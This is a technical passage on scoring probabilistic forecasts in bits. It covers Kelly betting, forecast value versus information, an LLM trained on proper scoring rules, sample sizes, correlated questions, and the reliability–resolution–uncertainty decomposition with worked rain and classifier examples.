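Roulston and Smith applied this to their forecasts of whether the temperature at Heathrow would be above or below average for the time of year. A person without a forecast has a log score of one bit on this question. Roulston and Smith took the probabilities from 51 runs of the European weather centre's model and averaged the scores over almost two years. The average was about 0.63 bits up to three days ahead. It rose with the lead time and reached one bit at nine days, where the forecast was no better than knowing the season.

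The lead of 0.37 bits corresponds to a factor of 2^0.37, or 1.29, so someone betting in proportion to the forecasts at even odds would increase their capital by 29% per bet. This is a geometric growth rate, the constant rate that would produce the same final capital. The ordinary average gain is higher. In the 80% example, it is 36% per bet, compared with a geometric rate of 21%. The Heathrow figure also depends on someone continuing to offer even odds, which a bookmaker with the same forecasts would not do.

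### Information and value

Most decisions are not bets of this kind. Kelly gives the example of a gambler whose wife allows him to bet one dollar a week but not to reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on the outcome with the highest expected return. At even odds, forecasts of 55% and 80% then lead to the same bet and the same winnings, although their log scores differ by 0.2 bits on average if the true chance is 80%. Weijs and colleagues compare a reservoir operator to this gambler, because each month brings new water however badly the last month went. Even for investors who can reinvest, a bit may be worth less than Kelly's figure. Erkip and Cover (1998) note in *The Efficiency of Investment Information* that in a general market the mutual information is only an upper limit on the extra growth that a clue makes possible.

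Roulston and Smith consider a simpler decision. An authority can grit the roads at cost C or risk a loss L if they freeze, and it should grit when the probability of freezing is at least C/L. If C/L is 0.2, improving a forecast from 0.3 to 0.9 is worth nothing to the authority, because it would grit either way. An authority with a ratio of 0.5 would grit only on the second forecast. The expected loss averaged over many users therefore depends on how their ratios are distributed. Roulston and Smith show that it follows the Brier score if all ratios are equally common, and the log score if the density of users with ratio a is proportional to 1/[a(1 − a)], which puts most ratios near 0 or 1. Bits thus measure average losses for a population in which protection is usually either very cheap or nearly as expensive as the damage, and few real groups of users are likely to fit that description.

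Weijs and colleagues reply, as they do about near misses, that a forecast's quality is separate from its value to a particular user. They recommend judging forecasts by value when deciding whether to pay for a forecasting system, and by information when choosing a model's structure and parameters.

They also tested whether fitting a model to a user's costs is better for that user. They fitted a model of the French Broad River in North Carolina to one year of data in two ways and tested it on nine other years. Precautions against a flood cost the user 0.2, and an unpredicted flood caused a loss of 1.

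| Model fitted to minimise | Yearly cost, fitting year | Yearly cost, test years |
|---|---|---|
| The user's cost | 1.6 | 2.47 |
| The log score | 3.8 | 2.29 |

In the fitting year, the model fitted to the user's costs did much better than the one fitted to the log score, but it did slightly worse afterwards. Weijs and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The costs depend only on whether the flow crossed the flood threshold and whether the user acted, so they provided little information for fitting, while the log score used every measured flow. A small difference on one river is weak evidence, and Weijs and colleagues say the result could reverse for a model that represents low flows badly.

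The distinction addresses the objection that the log score measures the wrong thing, but it also limits what a lead in bits can justify. An evaluator recommending a forecaster for a particular decision has to consider that decision as well as the scores, unless the person using the forecasts is a Kelly gambler.

### A language model trained on the log score

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained OpenAI's open-weight language model GPT-OSS-120B to forecast yes-or-no questions about news events. The model received each question with summaries of news articles from before a cutoff date. During training it wrote eight answers to each of 7,076 questions, and the training increased the probability of answers that scored above their group's average. The researchers trained one version with each of five proper scoring rules, keeping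 the questions and training settings the same. They then tested each version on 965 other questions, collected five forecasts per question, and averaged all the scores. The table converts their results from nats to bits and adds three simple forecasters.

| Forecaster | Average log score (bits) |
|---|---|
| 50% on every question | 1.000 |
| 27.0% on every question | 0.863 |
| 28.5% on every question | 0.862 |
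| Model before this training | 0.806 |
| Model trained on the Brier score | 0.748 |
| Model trained on the log score | 0.740 |

Training on the log score gained 0.065 bits per question, so the trained model gave the actual outcomes about 5% more probability than the original model did, as a geometric average. This more than doubled the model's lead over always stating the base rate, from 0.056 bits to 0.122 bits. More than half of the trained model's 0.26-bit lead over a coin toss comes from the base rate alone.

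The base rate of 28.5% is the share of test questions that resolved yes, which nobody could have known in advance. The hindsight hardly matters here, because forecasting the training questions' base rate of 27.0% every time would have scored worse by less than 0.001 bits per question.

The researchers also raised any probability below 0.001 to 0.001 and lowered any above 0.999 to 0.999. This limited the penalty for a single forecast to 9.97 bits, so the averages understate the penalty for any mistakes made with more extreme probabilities.

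Part of the gain doesn't require training. Taking the median of the five forecasts lowers the original model's score to 0.780 bits and the trained model's to 0.729, which narrows the gap to 0.052. The log-trained model's lead over the Brier-trained one is much less certain. It is only 0.008 bits in the main comparison, and the Brier-trained model leads when the researchers use the median or a single forecast. When they repeated both kinds of training three times with different random seeds, the log-trained models scored 0.017 bits better on average.

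### Luck in a finite record

How many questions does it take to tell a real lead from luck? Suppose that every event has a true chance of 80%, and that one forecaster always says 80% while another always says 70%. The first gains 0.193 bits on the second when the event happens and loses 0.585 bits when it doesn't. The average lead is 0.037 bits per question, with a standard deviation of 0.311. Over N independent questions, the standard error of the average lead is 0.311/√N. The expected lead equals two standard errors when

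N = (2 × 0.311/0.037)² ≈ 280

After only 100 questions, the worse forecaster is still ahead about 13% of the time.

This calculation assumes that both forecasters answer the same questions, so much of the luck cancels when their scores are compared. If each answered a separate set, they would need about 2,550 questions each, because an unlucky run of events would worsen only one forecaster's score.

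*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) does a similar calculation for the Brier score. A forecaster whose probabilities are ten points off competes against someone who knows the true chances, which are all near 50%. The worse forecaster wins 16% of the time over 100 questions and 2% of the time over 400. The log score requires a similar number of questions. If the true chance is 50% and the forecast is 60%, a two-standard-error lead takes about 390.

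Nobody knows the true chances in practice, so MacKay also gives a rule for comparing two forecasters. If their probabilities typically differ by 0.1, their average Brier scores over 100 questions should differ by more than 0.02 before one is judged better. MacKay won the York mathematics department's tournament for the 2010 football World Cup, which has 64 matches, by 0.002, and attributes the win to luck. The department switched to log scores after 2014, and some players who gambled on 100% forecasts near the end finished with infinite penalties.

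An evaluator can estimate the standard error of a difference in mean log score by dividing the standard deviation of the per-question differences by √N. With 965 independent questions, the language model's gain of 0.065 bits exceeds two standard errors if that standard deviation is below about one bit. Turtel and colleagues tested significance only for the Brier score, on which the log-trained model's improvement was significant at the 1% level.

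### Questions that are not independent

The sum of a forecaster's log scores is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the whole record only if the questions are independent or each forecast takes the earlier results into account. In most tournaments, people forecast many questions before any of them resolves. Suppose ten questions all depend on whether two countries sign a ceasefire, so that all ten resolve the same way. One forecaster says 80% on each and another says 70%. If the countries sign, the first forecaster's summed lead is 1.93 bits, a likelihood ratio of 3.8. But all ten questions depend on one uncertain event, so the real ratio is 0.8/0.7, or 1.14. If they don't sign, the sum favours the second forecaster by a factor of 58, when the real ratio is 1.5.

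The sum is wrong because it is calculated as if the first forecaster had given ten yeses a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or 0.11. A forecaster who understood the connection would have given ten yeses a probability of 0.8. The expected lead per question is still 0.037 bits, but ten linked questions provide only as much evidence as one. If all questions came in such groups, a two-standard-error lead would take about 2,800 questions instead of 280.

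Metaculus considered sharing tournament prizes in proportion to the exponential of each user's summed scores, which would have made prize shares behave like likelihood ratios. It noted that, with enough questions, this would give all the money to one user. If the questions were correlated, that user could win the whole prize because of a single event. Metaculus now uses the square of the summed Peer scores instead, and it lowers the weight of questions that are highly correlated with others.

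Turtel and colleagues faced a similar problem, since their five forecasts per question share one outcome. To avoid counting one outcome as five, they estimated their margins of error by repeatedly drawing whole questions at random, each with all five forecasts. This method does not correct for links between questions, such as several about the same war. Such links would make the true margins wider.

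## Splitting an average score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty

When every forecast concerns a different situation, an evaluator cannot tell how much of an average score is entropy and how much is divergence. But forecasters often use the same probability many times. If someone gives rain a 70% chance on 34 days, the evaluator can compare that probability with 34 outcomes. Grouping the forecasts by stated probability splits the average score into three terms that the evaluator can calculate from the record.

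### The derivation

Suppose a record contains N yes-or-no forecasts. The forecaster stated the probability fₖ on nₖ occasions, and the event occurred on a fraction oₖ of them. Over the whole record it occurred at the base rate, ō. The average log score within group k is a cross-entropy, with the observed frequency in place of the true probability, so it splits in the usual way:

H(oₖ, fₖ) = H(oₖ) + D(oₖ‖fₖ)

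Here H(oₖ) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability oₖ. Averaging over the groups, each weighted by its share of the forecasts, gives

average log score = Σ (nₖ/N) H(oₖ) + Σ (nₖ/N) D(oₖ‖fₖ)

The second sum is the reliability term. To break up the first sum, imagine another forecaster who always states the base rate. That forecaster's average score is H(ō) over the whole record. Calculated group by group, the same score is Σ (nₖ/N) [H(oₖ) + D(oₖ‖ō)]. The two expressions must be equal, so

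Σ (nₖ/N) H(oₖ) = H(ō) − Σ (nₖ/N) D(oₖ‖ō)

Substituting this into the average log score gives

average log score = H(ō) − Σ (nₖ/N) D(oₖ‖ō) + Σ (nₖ/N) D(oₖ‖fₖ)

average log score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

The uncertainty term is the entropy of the base rate. The resolution term measures how far the groups' frequencies are from the base rate, and the reliability term measures how far those frequencies are from the stated probabilities. Weijs (2011), in *Information Theory for Risk-based Water System Operation*, puts the equation into words: the user's remaining uncertainty is the initial uncertainty, minus the correct information in the forecasts, plus the wrong information.

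Allan Murphy derived a split of this kind for the Brier score in 1973. Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg extended it in 1982 to every proper score for events with two outcomes. Bröcker's *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2009) proved it for every strictly proper score and any finite number of outcomes. The version with KL divergences comes from *Kullback–Leibler Divergence as a Forecast Skill Score with Classic Reliability–Resolution–Uncertainty Decomposition* by Weijs, van Nooijen and van de Giesen (2010).

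### Resolution as mutual information

Over a long record, each group's frequency approaches the probability of the event given that forecast. Writing y for the outcome and f for the forecast, the expected resolution is

Σ P(f) Σ P(y|f) log₂ [P(y|f)/P(y)] = Σ P(y, f) log₂ [P(y, f)/(P(y)P(f))]

The right-hand side is the mutual information between forecast and outcome. For the forecaster who reads the barometer correctly, it is about 0.17 bits a day.

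Resolution depends only on how the forecasts group the days, not on the probabilities they assign. Suppose someone reads the barometer backwards and gives rain 0.45 on the days when its chance is 0.05, and 0.05 on the days when its chance is 0.45. The resolution is still 0.17 bits, but the reliability term rises from zero to 0.79 bits and the average score is 1.43 bits, worse than forecasting 50% every day. A user who noticed the mistake could swap the two probabilities and bring the reliability term back to zero.

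### A worked example with rain forecasts

*Probabilistic forecasts* (Hughes and Topp, 2015) applies the split to a published set of 346 rain forecasts, in which it rained 81 times. The forecaster used 11 different probabilities. The last two columns give each group's divergences in bits, converted from nats.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Rainy cases | Observed frequency | Divergence from stated probability | Divergence from base rate |
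|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 46 | 1 | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.271 |
| 0.1 | 55 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.078 | 0.285 |
| 0.2 | 59 | 5 | 0.085 | 0.073 | 0.111 |
| 0.3 | 41 | 5 | 0.122 | 0.129 | 0.058 |
| 0.4 | 19 | 4 | 0.211 | 0.118 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 22 | 8 | 0.364 | 0.054 | 0.061 |
| 0.6 | 22 | 6 | 0.273 | 0.317 | 0.006 |
| 0.7 | 34 | 16 | 0.471 | 0.164 | 0.192 |
| 0.8 | 24 | 16 | 0.667 | 0.070 | 0.606 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 8 | 0.727 | 0.171 | 0.783 |
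| 0.95 | 13 | 11 | 0.846 | 0.108 | 1.212 |

Take the 22 forecasts of 0.6. It rained on 6 of those occasions, a frequency of 0.273, so the divergence from the stated probability is

0.273 log₂(0.273/0.6) + 0.727 log₂(0.727/0.4) = 0.317 bits

Weighted by its 22/346 share of the record, this group adds 0.020 bits to the reliability term, more than any other group. It adds almost nothing to resolution, because its observed frequency of 0.273 is close to the base rate of 0.234. The forecaster averaged 1.16 bits on these occasions, worse than the 1 bit they would have scored by forecasting 50% every time.

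Averaging each of the last two columns, weighted by the number of forecasts, gives the full split:

0.785 − 0.243 + 0.103 = 0.645 bits

The forecasts therefore contained 0.243 bits of information about rain, but the forecaster beat the base rate by only 0.140 bits. Errors in the stated probabilities account for the other 0.103 bits.

### What recalibration could save

Recalibration replaces each stated probability with a better one based only on the original forecast. If the evaluator replaced each of the 11 probabilities with its observed frequency, the reliability term would be zero and the score on this record would fall to 0.542 bits.

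In every group in the table, it rained less often than the forecaster said, and the average forecast was 37% when the base rate was 23%. A simpler repair is therefore to divide all the stated odds of rain by 2.7, which turns a forecast of 0.6 into 0.36 and one of 0.95 into 0.88. This lowers the reliability term from 0.103 to 0.007 bits. It does not affect resolution, because forecasts that differed before still differ afterwards. A recalibration that merged groups could lower resolution.

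Bröcker proves that the recalibrated forecast has the best expected score of any forecast based on the original one alone. He also compares forecasters using an idea from DeGroot and Fienberg, who call one forecaster sufficient for another if the first could imitate the second's forecasts by adding random noise to their own. The sufficient forecaster has at least as much resolution under every strictly proper score, but can still have a worse total score because of poor reliability. If neither is sufficient for the other, Bröcker expects their ranking to depend on the scoring rule.

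### The same split for the Brier score

For the Brier score, the uncertainty term is ō(1 − ō), the resolution term is the average of (oₖ − ō)², and the reliability term is the average of (oₖ − fₖ)². For the rain data this gives 0.179 − 0.060 + 0.025 = 0.144.

According to *Why hydrological forecasts should be evaluated using information theory* (Weijs, Schoups and van de Giesen, 2010), a discussion draft of their hydrology paper, the Brier terms are second-order approximations of the information terms. The sense in which this is true becomes clear from expanding the KL divergence for two probabilities o and f that are close together:

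D(o‖f) ≈ (o − f)² / [2 ln 2 · f(1 − f)]

The numerator is the Brier divergence. For resolution, the base rate replaces f, so the denominator is the same for every group and the Brier term only needs to be multiplied by 4.02. For reliability, the denominator changes with the stated probability, so each group needs its own factor. The uncertainty terms match more loosely, since both fall from their maximum roughly in proportion to the square of the base rate's distance from 0.5.

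| Term | Brier score | Approximation in bits | Log score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.179 | 0.796 | 0.785 |
| Resolution | 0.060 | 0.242 | 0.243 |
| Reliability | 0.025 | 0.100 | 0.103 |

The agreement on resolution is partly luck, because the approximation is too high for one group and too low for the other. It gives 1.51 bits instead of 1.21 for the group at 0.95, and 0.18 bits instead of 0.27 for the group at 0.05.

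The factor for reliability is 2.9 at a stated probability of 0.5 and 15 at 0.05, and it grows without limit as the stated probability approaches 0 or 1. Suppose the forecaster had said 0 instead of 0.05 on the 46 occasions in the first group. It rained on one of them, so the reliability term of the log score would have been infinite. The Brier score would have improved slightly, because the observed frequency of 0.022 is closer to 0 than to 0.05. The Brier reliability term cannot exceed 1. Resolution is finite under both scores, since it cannot exceed the uncertainty term.

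### Information lost by grouping

After recalibration, 0.542 bits of the rain score remain. This remainder may not all be due to the unpredictability of the weather, because the forecaster may have given the same probability to days that the available evidence could have distinguished. The three-term split uses only the stated probabilities and the outcomes, so it cannot detect this.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (March 2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, separate this loss from the rest. Let X be the information available to the forecaster, S the stated forecast and Y the outcome. Then

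expected log score = reliability + I(Y; X | S) + H(Y | X)

The middle term is the mutual information between outcome and evidence once the forecast is known. The last term is the entropy that remains given all the evidence. In one example, there are two equally common kinds of case, and the event has a 90% chance in one and a 10% chance in the other. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated and scores 1 bit. Of this, 0.531 bits is lost information, and 0.469 bits is irreducible even when the kind is known. The split into uncertainty, resolution and reliability gives 1 − 0 + 0, which shows that the forecaster has no resolution but not whether any was available.

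Recalibration cannot recover the lost information. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado confirmed this using the Brier version of the split on simulated data, where they knew the true probabilities. Recalibration brought the reliability term close to zero but hardly changed the loss from grouping. Giving the model a second input variable reduced that loss, and rounding its forecasts to a few values increased it. With real data, the true probabilities are unknown, so an evaluator has to estimate the loss using a substitute, such as the forecasts of a much stronger model, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how close the substitute is to the true probabilities.

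### Too few cases in each group

The split holds exactly for any record, but the observed frequencies are only estimates. Even if a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, it will not rain on exactly 60% of the days with a forecast of 0.6, and every such discrepancy adds to the reliability term. In large samples, chance adds about half a nat per group to the total penalty, however many forecasts the group contains. With 11 groups and 346 forecasts, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would therefore show a reliability term of about

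11/(2 × 346) = 0.016 nats = 0.023 bits

The actual figure of 0.103 is far above this level, so the rain forecaster's bias is real. The 0.007 bits left after correcting the odds is well below that level, so there is no reason in this record to adjust the groups individually.

Chance also inflates resolution, because it scatters the observed frequencies around the base rate. Hughes and Burnett (2017), in *Evaluation of Probabilistic Disease Forecasts*, note that 2N times the mutual information in nats is G², a standard statistic for testing whether two variables are related. With 11 groups and two outcomes, G² averages about 10 when there is no relation. In a record of this size, forecasts unrelated to the weather would therefore appear to have about 0.021 bits of resolution.

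The estimated uncertainty term is too low by about 0.002 bits, and the three errors cancel in the total. Correcting each term gives 0.787 − 0.222 + 0.080 = 0.645. The approximation is rough here because a calibrated forecaster would expect only 2.3 rainy cases in the group at 0.05. The approximation fails when every forecast has a different probability. Each group then contains one case, with a frequency of 0 or 1, so the resolution term equals the uncertainty term and the reliability term equals the whole score, whatever the forecaster's ability. Evaluators avoid this by combining nearby probabilities into bins, but this ignores differences within each bin.

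These errors make recalibration look better than it is. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011), also by Bröcker, finds that splitting the score of a finite record gives too optimistic an estimate of the score recalibration can achieve, and recommends better estimators for the Brier and log scores. In the rain example, correcting for this bias reduces the apparent saving from 0.103 bits to 0.080. Using the 11 observed frequencies to forecast new days would lose about another 0.023 bits because of the errors in those frequencies, leaving a saving of 0.057. The correction to the odds estimates only one number instead of 11, so by the same reasoning it should save about 0.09 bits.

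Recalibration can make the log score worse. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado recalibrated four models of credit risk on one sample and tested them on another. The log score of a logistic regression improved from 1.05 to 0.79 bits, but that of a random forest, which averages many decision trees, worsened from 0.75 to 0.91. The average of the two models' forecasts scored 0.75 bits before recalibration and 1.08 after. None of the Brier scores changed by more than about 0.01, so an evaluator using only the Brier score would have noticed little difference.

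A related trap is to calculate the reliability term from the data used to set the probabilities. Hughes and Burnett describe a system that sorts crops into two risk categories. In the data used to build it, disease occurred in 5.8% of the low-risk crops and 60.9% of the high-risk ones. Using these frequencies as forecasts makes the reliability term zero by construction. In a new sample, disease occurred in 3 of 12 low-risk crops and 14 of 17 high-risk ones, and the split was

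0.98 − 0.25 + 0.21 = 0.94 bits

The resolution was almost the same as in the original data, so the system could still tell crops apart. Its probabilities were too low for the new sample. Chance would account for only about 0.05 bits of the reliability term.

### Errors in the observations

So far we have assumed that outcomes are recorded correctly, but a rain gauge can fail and a diagnosis can be wrong. Suppose a gauge is wrong 10% of the time, on wet and dry days alike. On days with a true 5% chance of rain, it will record rain 14% of the time. A forecaster who correctly says 0.05 then appears to have a reliability penalty of 0.084 bits, due entirely to the gauge.

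*Accounting for Observational Uncertainty in Forecast Verification* (Weijs and van de Giesen, 2011) extends the split to this case by treating each observation as a probability distribution. If a doubtful gauge reading implies a 90% chance that it rained, a 70% forecast has a cross-entropy of 0.637 bits. The KL divergence is 0.168 bits, and the remaining 0.469 bits are the entropy of the observation. Weijs and van de Giesen interpret the cross-entropy as the estimated loss relative to the truth, and the divergence as the loss relative to the uncertain observation. The two are equal when observations are perfect.

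They find that ignoring observation error can make forecasters look better or worse than they are, depending on the kind of error. Random errors usually make good forecasters look worse, as in the gauge example. A forecaster who relies on the same faulty instrument as the evaluator may look better, because both will make the same mistakes.

### Calibration and refinement in classifier training

Machine learning researchers use the same split with different names. They call reliability "calibration error" and uncertainty minus resolution "refinement error". In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) used the distinction to change how they train classifiers, which are models that assign probabilities to categories.

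Practitioners commonly measure a classifier's log score on validation data after each pass through the training data and keep the version with the best score. Berta and colleagues found that calibration error and refinement error often reach their lowest points at different times, so the version kept is a compromise between the two. A network may keep getting better at telling categories apart while becoming overconfident. Since overconfidence is easy to correct afterwards, they proposed choosing the version with the lowest refinement error and then recalibrating it.

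Grouping images by their stated probabilities would be impractical with 100 categories. Berta and colleagues avoid this by proving that refinement error is the lowest expected score that any relabelling of the forecasts can achieve. They estimate it with temperature scaling, a recalibration method that multiplies all the log-probabilities by one fitted number and rescales the resulting probabilities to sum to 1. The score after scaling estimates refinement error, and the drop from the original score estimates calibration error.

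They tested the method with two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and WideResNet, on three standard image sets. They held out 10% of the training images for validation and trained each model ten times on each set, with 300 passes per run. The table gives average log scores on test images, converted to bits. Both methods end with temperature scaling, so the difference comes only from the choice of version.

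| Images | Model | Chosen by log score | Chosen by refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.232 | 0.222 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 0.177 | 0.173 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 1.464 | 1.418 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 1.151 | 1.112 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 0.173 | 0.172 |
| SVHN | WideResNet | 0.157 | 0.157 |

The gains on CIFAR-100, about 0.04 bits per image, are well outside the margins of error, but those on SVHN are negligible. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 hardly changed, so the improvement was in the probabilities rather than in the number of correct answers.

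Berta and colleagues also tested three kinds of model on 196 tabular datasets. They found that the method helped on most datasets with at least 10,000 examples, but that results on smaller ones were noisy. They warn that the estimate of refinement error can overfit a small validation set, even though temperature scaling fits only one number. Temperature scaling also leaves a yes-or-no forecast of 0.5 unchanged, so it could not have corrected the rain forecaster's bias, which required a shift in the odds. Berta and colleagues note that the method needs a second parameter to provide that shift for unbalanced data such as these.
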